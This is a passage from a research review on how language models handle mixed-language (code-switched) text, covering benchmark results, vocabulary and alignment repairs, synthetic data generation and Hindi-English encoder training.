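| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
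| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average loss | – | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

Every model lost accuracy with every language. The losses are larger than they look, because guessing would answer about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions and a third of the XNLI questions correctly. If guessing scores 0.27 overall, Arabic nouns cut Llama 3B's lead over guessing by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20, and Llama 70B's lead by only about a tenth.

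The table doesn't support Mohamed and colleagues' expectation that the loss would grow with the distance between English and the other language. German is the closest relative of English among the four, yet German nouns caused a larger loss than Chinese ones, and Chinese nouns caused no more loss than French ones. Only Arabic fits the prediction, but ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, lost less with Arabic nouns than with nouns from the other three languages. How well a model has learned the second language seems to matter more than how much that language resembles English.

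Replacing about 20% of the words at random, without regard to grammar, did slightly less damage than replacing nouns, which was also contrary to expectation. The average loss was 0.050, compared with 0.056 for nouns. This doesn't show that grammar is irrelevant, because random replacement also affects words such as *the* and *of*, which a reader can often do without, while a noun may be what the question is about. Unlike adversarial tests, neither method searches for the most damaging replacements.

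Adding more languages made little difference. On MMLU alone, the eight models averaged 63.8% in English, about 58% with nouns from two other languages, and 57.5% with nouns from all four.

### English nouns in other languages

Mohamed and colleagues also did the reverse, putting English nouns into Arabic, German, French and Chinese questions. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in seven, and fell by one point in the other. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B in Arabic, from 0.35 to 0.48.

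The next table averages the eight models' scores in both experiments.

| Other language | All in that language | That language with English nouns | English with that language's nouns | All in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.465 | 0.526 | 0.536 | 0.605 |
| German | 0.511 | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.605 |
| French | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.605 |
| Chinese | 0.519 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.605 |

Scores on all the mixed versions fall between those on the two single-language versions, much as they do for mixed queries in searches of English documents. A simple explanation is that these models understand English words best and lose accuracy as other words replace them. Mohamed and colleagues instead attribute the losses in English questions to difficulty with disrupted sentences, but that doesn't explain why adding English nouns to Arabic sentences, which also disrupts them, raised the scores.

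Results from the two largest models are some evidence that mixing languages itself lowers scores. Qwen 72B scored 0.69 on questions wholly in English and 0.68 on those wholly in German or French, but 0.66 on English questions with German nouns and 0.65 on those with French nouns. Llama 70B also did worse on these mixed questions than on either single-language version, by at least a point. If only the words mattered and not the mixing, models that handle both languages about equally well should have lost almost nothing. But a few poor noun replacements by Claude could produce gaps this small, and the same models lost nothing on French or German questions with English nouns.

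### Rare facts in mixed questions

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, used harder questions in their benchmark, CodeMixQA, which they built from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts. GPT-5.2 mixed each of twelve languages into the English questions in four ways: replacing words at random, mixing as naturally as it could, keeping English grammar, and keeping the other language's grammar. For Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, it also wrote versions in Latin letters.

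Native speakers rated a sample of the mixed questions from 1 to 5 on how natural they were and how well they kept the original meaning. The table lists their average ratings underneath the models' F1 scores.

| | English original | Random | Natural | English grammar | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 16.99 | 17.81 | 16.35 | 17.67 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.70 | 20.89 | 20.57 | 21.45 | 20.44 |
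| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 21.59 | 22.17 | 24.08 | 21.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.79 | 36.35 | 37.32 | 36.86 |
| Average of 11 models | 16.89 | 14.51 | 14.58 | 14.94 | 14.42 |
| Human rating: naturalness | – | 3.53 | 3.68 | 2.99 | 3.88 |
| Human rating: meaning | – | 4.27 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 4.45 |

Winata and colleagues found that models lost about 11% of their English score on average. GPT-4.1 lost 8% and GPT-OSS 120B lost 21%. Some of the weaker models lost almost nothing, but their English scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

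The models' average score was highest on the questions with English grammar, which people found least natural. Winata and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between naturalness and performance. But the average scores for the two grammatical forms differ by only half a point, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Llama 3.3 did better with the other language's grammar.

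Writing the Indian languages in Latin letters changed GPT-4.1's scores by less than a point. GPT-OSS 120B lost more than 4 points in Bengali and Marathi but nothing in Urdu, so the effect of romanisation depends on both the model and the language. GPT-4.1 scored lowest on the questions mixed with Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra, but this is weak evidence about comprehension. Raters gave those questions only about 2.7 for meaning, so many of them may no longer have meant the same thing as the originals.

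CodeMixQA has no fully translated questions, but Park and colleagues added them for their study of anchor bias. On average, mixed questions again scored between the single-language ones, with an F1 of 14.8 for English questions, 11.3 for mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 for mixed questions with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 for full translations. Three Qwen models were exceptions, scoring 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on mixed questions with the other language's grammar than on full translations.

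Park and colleagues scored each answer by the words it shared with an English reference answer. A model that names the right person in Korean letters gets no credit, so some of the drop in scores may come from the language of the reply rather than from the model misunderstanding the question. Winata and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, which may be why they found a much smaller difference between the two grammatical forms.

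They also examined the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which was consistently in English even when most of the question was not. Using GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, they found more faulty steps in Qwen3 30B's reasoning on mixed questions than on English ones, most often unsupported claims. This is weak evidence that mixing harms reasoning, because a model that fails to recall an obscure fact will often make an unsupported claim however well it reasons, and the judge itself had trouble with mixed text.

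### Exam questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions

Besides its word-labelling tasks, CodeMixBench includes mixed-language versions of MMLU, GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Yang and Chai had GPT-4 Turbo swap words and phrases between English questions and their translations. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU and each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. GPT-4o scored 85.60 on English questions.

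| English mixed with | Share of Common Crawl | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.594% | 86.30 |
| Dutch | 1.910% | 85.37 |
| French | 4.307% | 85.28 |
| German | 5.263% | 84.60 |
| Chinese | 4.423% | 82.97 |
| Hindi | 0.185% | 82.13 |
| Arabic | 0.617% | 80.35 |
| Bengali | 0.106% | 78.28 |
| Marathi | 0.024% | 77.98 |
| Nepali | 0.044% | 76.70 |
| Tamil | 0.042% | 70.77 |

The English score comes from a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, so differences of up to about 3 points may be due to chance. The differences for the four European languages and Chinese are within that range, but the 15-point loss with Tamil is far too large to be explained this way.

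Yang and Chai attribute the pattern partly to differences between language families and partly to the amount of training data. Chinese helps separate the two explanations because it is unrelated to English but common on the web. The small loss for Chinese suggests that training data matters more, in line with the results for Chinese nouns. The translations that supplied the Tamil and Nepali words may also have been worse, which would lower those scores without any fault in the model.

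Mixing languages lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy less on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA. The model solved 95.2% of the English arithmetic problems and between 92.1% and 94.1% of the mixed ones, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 83.7% to between 79.3% and 81.1%. Newer models also lost less accuracy than their predecessors. When the arithmetic problems included Arabic, Llama 2 70B fell from 58.8% to 37.9%, and Llama 3 70B fell from 93.9% to 89.0%.

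### Newer models and Romanian satire

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested whether several models newer than GPT-4o could tell if a sentence from a Romanian news or satire site was factual or satirical. A program mixed each sentence with English, German, French and Italian, using four methods that ranged from replacing half the words at random to having a language model rewrite the sentence freely. Reviewers approved 391 of these sentences as a smaller, cleaner test set. The table gives macro-F1 scores with no examples in the prompt.

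| Model | Romanian only | Mixed | Mixed, approved by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 55.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 59.1 |

Mixing lowered Gemma 3's score by nearly 13 points, but lowered the scores of Gemma 4 and the two small GPT models by only 1 or 2. Gemma 3 already labeled 76% of the factual sentences satirical in plain Romanian, and this rose to 98% after random replacement. It may have treated the mixing itself as a sign of satire. That would be a reasonable guess for a news report half in German, and doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to understand the words.

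The lower scores in the last column don't show that natural mixing is harder. All 391 approved sentences come from a sample of 50 Romanian originals, and a few difficult originals could lower every model's score. Smădu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol only on these sentences, with no Romanian-only versions for comparison, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, those three models lose to mixing, and we can't infer it from GPT-6 Luna's small losses on this task.

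### Natural switches and altered ones

A model can answer a mixed-language question correctly by working out what it means, without having learned how bilinguals mix languages. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) tested whether models had learned this, using pairs of sentences that differ only slightly. They collected up to 1,000 natural sentences for each of 11 language pairs, mostly from tweets, and used a program to make one change to each sentence.

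One German-English tweet reads *And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei* ("And I said maybe sing a bit more quietly, or I'll call the police"). The program translates the word just after the switch, so *etwas* becomes *a little* and the switch moves one word to the right. Both versions have the same meaning and switch languages once, so they can't be told apart by understanding them or by measuring how much they mix languages.

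The probability that a language model gives to a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the words. Sterner and Teufel compared the two versions by their margin:

margin = log P(natural sentence) − log P(altered sentence)

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the natural sentence than to the altered one. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2 means that the natural sentence is about seven times as probable. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and guessing would score 50%.

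Llama 3.1 405B scored 74.8% on German-English, and four smaller Llama models scored between 62.9% and 73.2%. Five bilinguals who judged samples of the same pairs scored between 76.1% and 84.6%. Larger Llama models also did better on Spanish-English and Turkish-German, but size made no significant difference on Chinese-English, possibly because the two languages share no script and so no subwords.

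The model's preferences followed those of the bilingual judges even when the judges preferred an altered sentence to the original tweet. All three judges did so in 22 of 335 pairs, and Llama 405B usually did too. Memorisation can't explain this, since a model that had memorised the original tweets would have preferred them.

However, mistakes in the altered sentences could help both people and models identify them. When Teufel checked 100 German-English pairs, 84 contained real switching, and only 76% of those were free of errors that gave the altered version away. If Llama 405B was right about every pair with such an error, it was right about only 67% of the pairs without one. In one pair, the program had replaced the misspelt English word *belive* with a correctly spelt German one. The model may also favour the version with fewer subwords, because each extra subword lowers a sentence's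 probability.

Margins were larger overall when the word that changed was closed-class than when it was open-class. Closed-class words belong to small, fixed groups such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, while open-class words include verbs and adjectives. This pattern appeared in every language pair, although the difference was not significant for German-English and Italian-English. On German-English, the average size of the margin was 7.9 for auxiliaries and 6.5 for pronouns, compared with 5.5 for verbs and 3.8 for adjectives.

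Sterner and Teufel connect this result to an old claim that bilinguals switch less freely at closed-class words. The averages ignore each margin's sign, so they measure how strongly the model reacted to the change, not how often it gave the natural sentence the higher probability. Closed-class words are also easy to predict in ordinary text, so replacing one with any other word would sharply lower the sentence's probability.

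### Replies in an unexpected language

People who mix languages in a prompt rarely say which language they want back. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 Korean-English conversations with a chatbot and found an explicit request for a response language in only 45. They then built a benchmark from prompts for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the expected language. One prompt is a question in English about why to do a 워밍업 세트 ("warm-up set") before the main 운동 ("exercise"). Annotators expected an answer in English, the language of the sentence's grammar.

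When English sentences contained Korean nouns, models often replied in Korean. Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to 21.7% of these sentences, GPT-5.1 to 24.4%, and Qwen 2.5 to 75.2%. When Korean sentences contained English nouns, the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. The bias toward the non-English language also appeared with Chinese and Indonesian. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English sentences with Chinese nouns.

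The models can write in either language, and these failures do not come from misunderstanding the text. When the prompt specified a language for the reply, all five models used it almost every time. Without that instruction, they relied on superficial cues and were more likely to reply in Korean if the prompt contained a larger share of Korean letters or ended with a Korean word.

A Korean reply is an understandable guess, since someone who types Korean nouns can presumably read Korean. But for over 92% of the prompts, annotators said that a reply in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language they want in later prompts.

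Prompts that combine an instruction in one language with a text in the other are even harder. A Korean request to explain an English passage should get a Korean answer, while a Korean request to edit the passage should get an English one. The five models used the expected language in 57.9% to 68.0% of these cases.

### Switching languages in fiction

A model that writes mixed text has to decide where to switch languages and why. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to write Chinese stories with some English in them, using 407 prompts for stories of about 700 characters and 400 for about 4,000. GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the character could plausibly make each switch, whether it suited the moment, and whether it added anything. They also judged each story as a whole.

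Nearly all the switches were plausible for the character, averaging 4.98 out of 5 in the short stories. They averaged 3.26 for suiting the moment and 3.23 for adding something. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because plausibility is the share of yes-or-no checks a switch passes, while the other two are ratings from 1 to 5.

In a more informative test, Jiang and colleagues had the judges compare 72 switches with versions that said the same thing in Chinese. For switches that had scored well for adding something, the judges preferred the original 57% of the time and the Chinese version 22% of the time. For switches that had scored poorly, the judges preferred the original 30% of the time and saw no difference 49% of the time, so many of the weaker switches were harmless but unnecessary.

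GPT-5.5 had the highest total for short stories, 15.54 out of 20, and GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest for long ones, 17.77. The order at the top is uncertain because both judges were also among the models being ranked. In the short stories, GPT-5.6-Sol rated GPT models about half a point higher than expected from the human ratings, and its own total was only 0.04 below GPT-5.5's. The two judges' average scores still agreed well with those of three human raters. The main results include no stories by bilingual authors, so they don't show how close any model comes to a person's use of two languages.

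## What repairs recover and what they reveal

A model may fail on mixed text because it lacks some of the words, the spelling is unfamiliar, or it was trained on few sentences that combine two languages. A repair that changes only one of these factors can separate the causes, which benchmark scores rarely do. For example, adding words to a model's vocabulary should help only if missing words were part of the problem.

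### Adding Chinese and Japanese words to English models

The search model e5-large-v2 learned mainly from English and did badly on English queries with Chinese or Japanese phrases. Zeng and colleagues tried to repair it by adding frequent Chinese or Japanese words to its vocabulary and leaving the rest of the model alone. Each new word needs a vector, which they computed from a bilingual dictionary in two steps:

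v(s) = (1/|T(s)|) × the sum of e(k) over all subwords k in T(s)

e(w) = (1/|N(w)|) × the sum of v(s) over all translations s in N(w)

T(s) is the list of subwords the tokeniser produces for the English word s, e(k) is the model's existing vector for subword k, and N(w) is the set of English translations of the new word w. Suppose the dictionary translates 教师 as *teacher* and *instructor*. If *teacher* is a single subword at (1, 0), and *instructor* splits into subwords at (0, 2) and (2, 2), then the vector for *instructor* is their average, (1, 2). Averaging the vectors for *teacher* and *instructor* gives 教师 the vector (1, 1). A word with no translation in the dictionary gets a random vector.

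The table gives average scores on CSR-L, the hand-written mixed queries, for e5-large-v2 and a smaller English model.

| Model and added language | English queries | Mixed queries, before | Mixed queries, after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2, Chinese | 47.22 | 35.32 | 43.50 | 69% |
| e5-large-v2, Japanese | 47.22 | 34.70 | 39.80 | 41% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, Chinese | 42.45 | 30.09 | 37.73 | 62% |
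| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, Japanese | 42.45 | 29.94 | 34.34 | 35% |

For Chinese, a crude repair removed most of e5-large-v2's loss, including 80% of it on Touché and 85% on TREC-COVID. These results are evidence against Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that code-switching is "not merely a vocabulary coverage issue" and that progress depends more on new training data than on better translation or alignment. The remaining loss doesn't measure the effect of switching itself, because the repair is imperfect. Dictionaries lack some words, and averaging a word's translations mixes its different senses.

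The Japanese results are weaker evidence. On Touché, the repair recovered only 21% of the loss. The dictionary may have covered fewer of the Japanese words. Counting the query words that received a dictionary vector would test this. The score before the repair is 22.88 in both languages, which may be a copying error.

The repair turns a Chinese word into a single token and gives that token the meaning of the word's English translations. Giving the new tokens random vectors instead would show how much each change contributes. The added meaning probably matters more, because a single token with a meaningless vector is little use for finding documents about tenure. The repaired model in effect translates the Chinese words into English one at a time, and its strong results support the view that most of the loss in CSR-L comes from the ordinary difficulty of searching across languages.

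### Generating mixed sentences

Adding words to a model's vocabulary does not train it to handle mixed sentences. That takes further training on millions of such sentences, which many researchers generate from translations. They follow Poplack's equivalence constraint, which allows a switch only where it suits the word order of both languages. The generator that Pratapa and colleagues used for their word vectors has to find those places.

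*She bought a new car* is *Ella compró un carro nuevo* in Spanish and *Usne ek nayi gaadi kharidi*, literally "she a new car bought", in Hindi. A switch between languages is safe at a boundary if the words before it in one language translate the words before it in the other. With Spanish, a switch is safe after *she*, *bought* and *a*, but not between *new* and *car*. With Hindi, it is safe only after *she*, because the verb comes last. Each stretch between safe boundaries can appear in either language.

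| Languages | Stretches | Mixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | she / bought / a / new car | 2⁴ − 2 = 14 |
| English and Hindi | she / bought a new car | 2² − 2 = 2 |

Subtracting the two versions that are entirely in one language leaves 14, including *She compró a new car* and *Ella bought a carro nuevo*.

On this strict reading, the constraint rules out *Usne ek new car kharidi*, which puts an English phrase into a Hindi frame. Insertions like this are common in real Hindi-English text. This may help explain why, as Samanta, Reddy and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Deep Generative Model for Code-Switched Text*, constraint-based generation works well for Spanish and English but less well for Hindi and English. They instead trained a neural network that generates Hindi-English sentences by first choosing a sequence of languages and then words to fit it. Adding these sentences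 to a language model's training data lowered perplexity on real mixed tweets by about a third.

A model that learns to generate mixed text normally needs real examples in the language pair it imitates. In *Code-Switched Text Synthesis in Unseen Language Pairs*, Hsu, Ray and colleagues (2023) tried to do without them. They added a small module to a translation model, trained only the module on mixed text in seven language pairs, and tested it on an eighth. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference sentence. The best version reached 24.85 for Spanish-English and 12.16 for Hindi-English, compared with 7.80 and 6.61 for a program that swapped words for their translations. Some of what the module learned about switching must therefore apply across language pairs. A model whose training included Hindi-English mixed text still scored much higher on that pair, at 28.88.

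### Further training on mostly synthetic text

Khanuja and colleagues trained mBERT further to predict masked words, first in synthetic sentences and then in real ones. They used 2 million synthetic and 93,000 real sentences for Hindi and English, and 8 million synthetic and 93,000 real sentences for Spanish and English. They then trained the original and the modified mBERT on each task in GLUECoS. Scores are F1, except for inference, which is measured by accuracy.

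| Task | Test items | mBERT | Modified mBERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification, Hindi-English | 406 | 95.87 | 96.60 | +0.73 |
| Language identification, Spanish-English | 3,014 | 95.97 | 96.24 | +0.27 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Hindi-English (UD) | 215 | 87.16 | 88.06 | +0.90 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Hindi-English (FG) | 264 | 63.42 | 63.31 | −0.11 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Spanish-English | 274 | 93.33 | 93.62 | +0.29 |
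| Named entities, Hindi-English | 309 | 74.96 | 78.21 | +3.25 |
| Named entities, Spanish-English | 3,421 | 59.69 | 61.77 | +2.08 |
| Sentiment, Hindi-English | 1,261 | 58.24 | 59.35 | +1.11 |
| Sentiment, Spanish-English | 211 | 66.03 | 69.31 | +3.28 |
| Question answering, Hindi-English | 63 | 71.96 | 68.01 | −3.95 |
| Inference, Hindi-English | 130 | 61.09 | 63.10 | +2.01 |

Nine of the eleven scores rose, by up to 3.3 points. The largest change was a 4-point loss on question answering, which Khanuja and colleagues attribute to transliteration errors or differences between the texts. The test has 63 questions, so the loss amounts to two or three questions and could be chance. The gain on inference also amounts to two or three items and could be chance too.

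Khanuja and colleagues attribute the gains to mixed-language text using words differently from either language alone. But they did not train a third mBERT on the same amount of single-language text from the same sources. The entity and sentiment datasets come from social media, while mBERT's original training text came from Wikipedia, so further training on informal text could have produced part of the improvement even without language mixing.

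### A billion tokens of Hindi-English tweets

Synthetic text was the usual choice because researchers had little real mixed text. For *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT*, Nayak and Joshi (2022) collected 52.9 million Hindi-English sentences from Twitter, about a billion tokens, all in Latin letters. Each sentence has at least two Hindi and two English words. They trained English BERT, mBERT and XLM-R further on this corpus to produce HingBERT, HingMBERT and HingRoBERTa. The table gives F1 on GLUECoS tasks with the Hindi in Latin letters, before and after this training.

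| Starting model | Named entities | Part-of-speech tagging (UD) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 79.27 / 81.80 | 83.70 / 88.42 | 59.16 / 63.72 |
| mBERT | 76.64 / 80.09 | 83.68 / 89.47 | 58.42 / 63.51 |
| XLM-R | 77.01 / 81.13 | 87.24 / 90.17 | 61.57 / 66.43 |

All nine scores rose by 2.5 to 5.8 points. English BERT finished within about a point of mBERT on tagging and beat it on the other two tasks, so the Hindi that mBERT had learned from Wikipedia in Devanagari helped little here. Pires and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their test of two scripts.

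Most of the gain on romanised text probably came from learning how people spell Hindi in Latin letters. If the models had mainly learned from the tweets how to handle switching, the gain should have carried over to Hindi written in Devanagari. For tagging, it did not. On the same tagging data with its Hindi in Devanagari, HingMBERT scored 86.71, slightly below the original mBERT's 86.87. A variant that Nayak and Joshi trained on the tweets in both scripts scored 89.31.

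On named entities, however, HingMBERT raised the score even in Devanagari, from 74.79 to 78.78, so it had learned something besides spelling. That could be how bilinguals switch languages or how people mention names on Twitter.

Nayak and Joshi conclude that real mixed text works better than synthetic text. On Hindi-English entity recognition in Devanagari, mBERT gained 4.9 points from their tweets in both scripts and 3.3 from the mostly synthetic text that Khanuja and colleagues used. But the tweets also provided more than twenty times as many sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger gain came from using real text or from using more of it. Mazumder and Anil, however, cite a 2021 study by Santy and colleagues in which natural mixed data improved encoders more than synthetic data did. They also report an earlier result for language models, where training on synthetic sentences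 before real ones helped about as much as doubling the amount of real text.

### What training in one script damages

A model can score better on mixed text while getting worse elsewhere. Mazumder and colleagues tested HingRoBERTa on their retrieval task, in which an encoder must pick a sentence's counterpart from eleven candidates. They also tested HingRoBERTa-Mixed, which was trained further on the tweets in both scripts. The table shows the percentage of correct choices using last-layer vectors.

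| Query and candidates | XLM-R | HingRoBERTa (Latin letters) | HingRoBERTa-Mixed (both scripts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to mixed | 50.56 | 64.94 | 86.95 |
| Mixed to English | 50.67 | 72.14 | 92.37 |
| English to Hindi | 58.81 | 15.02 | 83.20 |
| Hindi to English | 54.33 | 27.54 | 84.98 |
| Hindi to mixed | 38.37 | 26.19 | 72.88 |
| Mixed to Hindi | 40.46 | 14.48 | 77.78 |

HingRoBERTa connects English with mixed text much better than XLM-R does, but its score from English to Hindi is only 6 points above guessing. Mazumder and colleagues call this a trade-off between adapting to mixed text and keeping the two languages aligned. Training on both scripts improved all six scores (last column), so the trade-off is avoidable. The two versions predict mixed text almost equally well, with perplexities of 16.2 and 16.4, so a test on mixed text alone would not detect the poor alignment between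 English and Hindi.

Raw dot products can exaggerate such differences, but a sentiment test confirms this one. Mazumder and colleagues trained classifiers on English translations of mixed tweets and tested them on Hindi translations in Devanagari. XLM-R had a macro-F1 of 0.63 and HingRoBERTa-Mixed 0.68. HingRoBERTa had 0.25, below the score of about 0.33 expected from random guessing with three labels. When the training tweets were in Hindi too, HingRoBERTa reached 0.72, slightly above XLM-R, which shows that it could still learn to classify Devanagari text but had lost the ability to apply what it learned from English.

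HingRoBERTa-Mixed may have done so well partly because it trained on the same sentences in both scripts, and not only because it saw Devanagari text. Nayak and Joshi made their Devanagari corpus by transliterating the tweets, so the model may have learned which spellings correspond. Training on unrelated Hindi text in Devanagari instead would show whether the matching sentences mattered.

These comparisons depend on both models having started from XLM-R. L3Cube, the research group in Pune that released the models, confirms this for the Latin-letter version in the *HingRoBERTa* model card, and Nayak and Joshi describe the other as a mixed-script version of the same model.

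The corresponding comparison for mBERT is problematic because Mazumder and colleagues list the model they call Hing-mBERT under the file name *hing-bert*, which Nayak and Joshi use for the model built on English BERT. The file sizes match Nayak and Joshi's naming. L3Cube's *hing-bert* weights take up 438 MB, or about 110 million parameters at four bytes each, the size of English BERT. Its *hing-mbert* weights take up 712 MB, or about 178 million parameters, the size of mBERT.

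English-to-Hindi retrieval drops from 74.87 for mBERT to 32.30 for "Hing-mBERT", but the two models have different origins. "Hing-mBERT" started from English BERT, which had no link between English and Hindi to lose. The origin of the version trained on both scripts is less clear. The model card for L3Cube's *HingBERT-Mixed* describes it as a base BERT model, while Nayak and Joshi report mixed-script versions only of mBERT and XLM-R. The evidence that mixed training can damage the link between two languages thus comes from XLM-R.

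### Pulling three versions of a sentence together

Mazumder and colleagues tried to repair the alignment directly. They trained each encoder further on about 17,000 of their English-Hindi-mixed triples. The loss adds an alignment term to the encoder's original training loss:

loss = original loss + λ × alignment loss

alignment loss = (1/3) × [(1 − e · h) + (1 − e · c) + (1 − h · c)]

Here e, h and c are the vectors of the English, Hindi and mixed versions, scaled to length one. The program averages the alignment loss over a batch of triples. The loss is zero if all three vectors point the same way. The weight λ is 0.05.

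They measured success with their combined score for retrieval, the balance score:

balance = mean accuracy − directional bias − spread

Directional bias is the average gap between the two directions of a language pair, and spread is the standard deviation of the three pairs' average scores. The parts for mBERT are as follows.

| Part | mBERT | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 45.3 | 63.6 |
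| Directional bias | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| Spread | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Balance | 14.20 | 50.97 |

Half of the gain comes from higher accuracy, and nearly all the rest comes from smaller gaps between directions. Subtracting each language's average vector might have narrowed those gaps without any training.

Mazumder and colleagues also trained mBERT and XLM-R on the same triples with only the original loss, which shows how much the alignment loss contributed.

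| Model | As released | Triples, original loss only | Triples, with alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 14.20 | 15.06 | 50.97 |
| XLM-R | 39.53 | 43.88 | 47.50 |
| HingRoBERTa | 3.74 | – | 58.98 |
| HingRoBERTa-Mixed | 73.09 | – | 73.50 |

Without the alignment loss, mBERT hardly improved, even though its original loss includes judging whether two sentences belong together, and the sentence pairs here were translations. XLM-R made more than half of its gain without that loss. Adding the alignment loss lowered XLM-R's mean accuracy from 53.5 to 52.2 because English-Hindi retrieval got worse, but the balance score still rose because results for the three language pairs became more alike.

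Even before alignment, HingRoBERTa-Mixed scored much higher than the aligned XLM-R, and alignment improved it very little. Training on plenty of text in both scripts seems to have had the same effect as alignment, without translations. But that training used tens of millions of sentences, while alignment raised HingRoBERTa's score from 3.74 to 58.98 with 17,000 triples.

Better alignment did little to improve results on mixed text itself. The next table shows macro-F1 for sentiment classifiers that Mazumder and colleagues trained on mixed tweets, then tested on both mixed tweets and Hindi translations.

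| Model | Test text | As released | Triples, original loss only | Triples, with alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Mixed | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.629 |
| mBERT | Hindi | 0.310 | 0.354 | 0.428 |
| XLM-R | Mixed | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| XLM-R | Hindi | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.659 |

On mixed tweets, nearly all the improvement came from further training on the triples, and the alignment loss made mBERT's result slightly worse. The alignment loss helped more on Hindi test tweets, as we would expect of a loss that pulls translations together. Two other losses, which also push unrelated sentences apart, gave mBERT balance scores of 86.78 and 83.79. Classifiers built on these versions were not consistently better, so a high balance score is a poor guide to how useful an encoder is.

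The only other task was detecting hate speech, where alignment again made results more consistent across the three versions of the test tweets. Both tasks classify a whole tweet from its sentence vector, which the alignment loss adjusts directly. Finding names and labeling parts of speech rely on the vectors of individual words, which the loss affects only indirectly, and it is unknown whether alignment helps with these tasks in mixed text.

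### Mixed text in the pretraining of large models

Researchers have also included mixed text in the training of large language models, usually to improve the models' command of individual languages. They expect sentences with words from two languages to help a model connect those languages. Mazumder and Anil describe a 2025 method by Yoo and colleagues that trains a model first on sentences with switched words, then on text that switches languages between sentences, and finally on single-language text. The method improved models in Korean, Japanese and Indonesian. Another 2025 project, by Wang and colleagues, included mixed text in pretraining from scratch.

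A 2026 experiment by Shao and colleagues raises doubts about how much the mixing itself contributes. Mazumder and Anil report that removing all documents with two languages from the pretraining data lowered translation scores by 56%. These documents include both text that switches languages and parallel text, where a passage appears next to its translation. Losing the parallel text caused most of the drop. This fits the results for encoders, where translations were what brought the vectors of different languages together.

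Translation scores don't show whether mixed pretraining helps a model to read mixed questions. A fair test would train two models on the same single-language and parallel text, adding mixed text for one and an equal amount of other text for the other. Both models would then get the same questions in mixed and single-language versions. The test should also include questions written entirely in the less common language, in its usual script, to catch the kind of damage seen in HingRoBERTa. Mazumder and Anil found few studies that check how mixed training affects single-language ability, and several of those report no loss.

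## What a score on mixed text shows about generalisation

People who call a model multilingual may mean that it works in each of several languages, answering English questions in English and Spanish questions in Spanish. They may also mean that it can transfer a task between languages, learning it from English examples and then doing it in Spanish. Or they may mean that it can combine languages within a sentence, for example by recognising that a Spanish clause is about Sally, who was named in the English clause before it. A model may be unable to combine two languages in this way even if it works in both and transfers well between them.

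### Why XNLI cannot test combining languages

XNLI tests whether a model can tell if a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither, in 15 languages. Researchers usually train a model on English pairs and test it in all 15 languages, so a high score is good evidence that the model can transfer the task from English to the others. But both sentences in a pair are always in the same language. A program that identified each pair's language and passed the pair to a separate model for that language could get a high score, even if none of the 15 models could handle a mixed sentence.

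Tan and Joty (*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, 2021) changed the test so that the premise and hypothesis were in different languages, and XLM-R base's accuracy fell from 74.06% to 66.09%. Each sentence was still entirely in one language, so even this harder version only requires a model to compare sentences across languages, not to interpret a sentence that mixes them.

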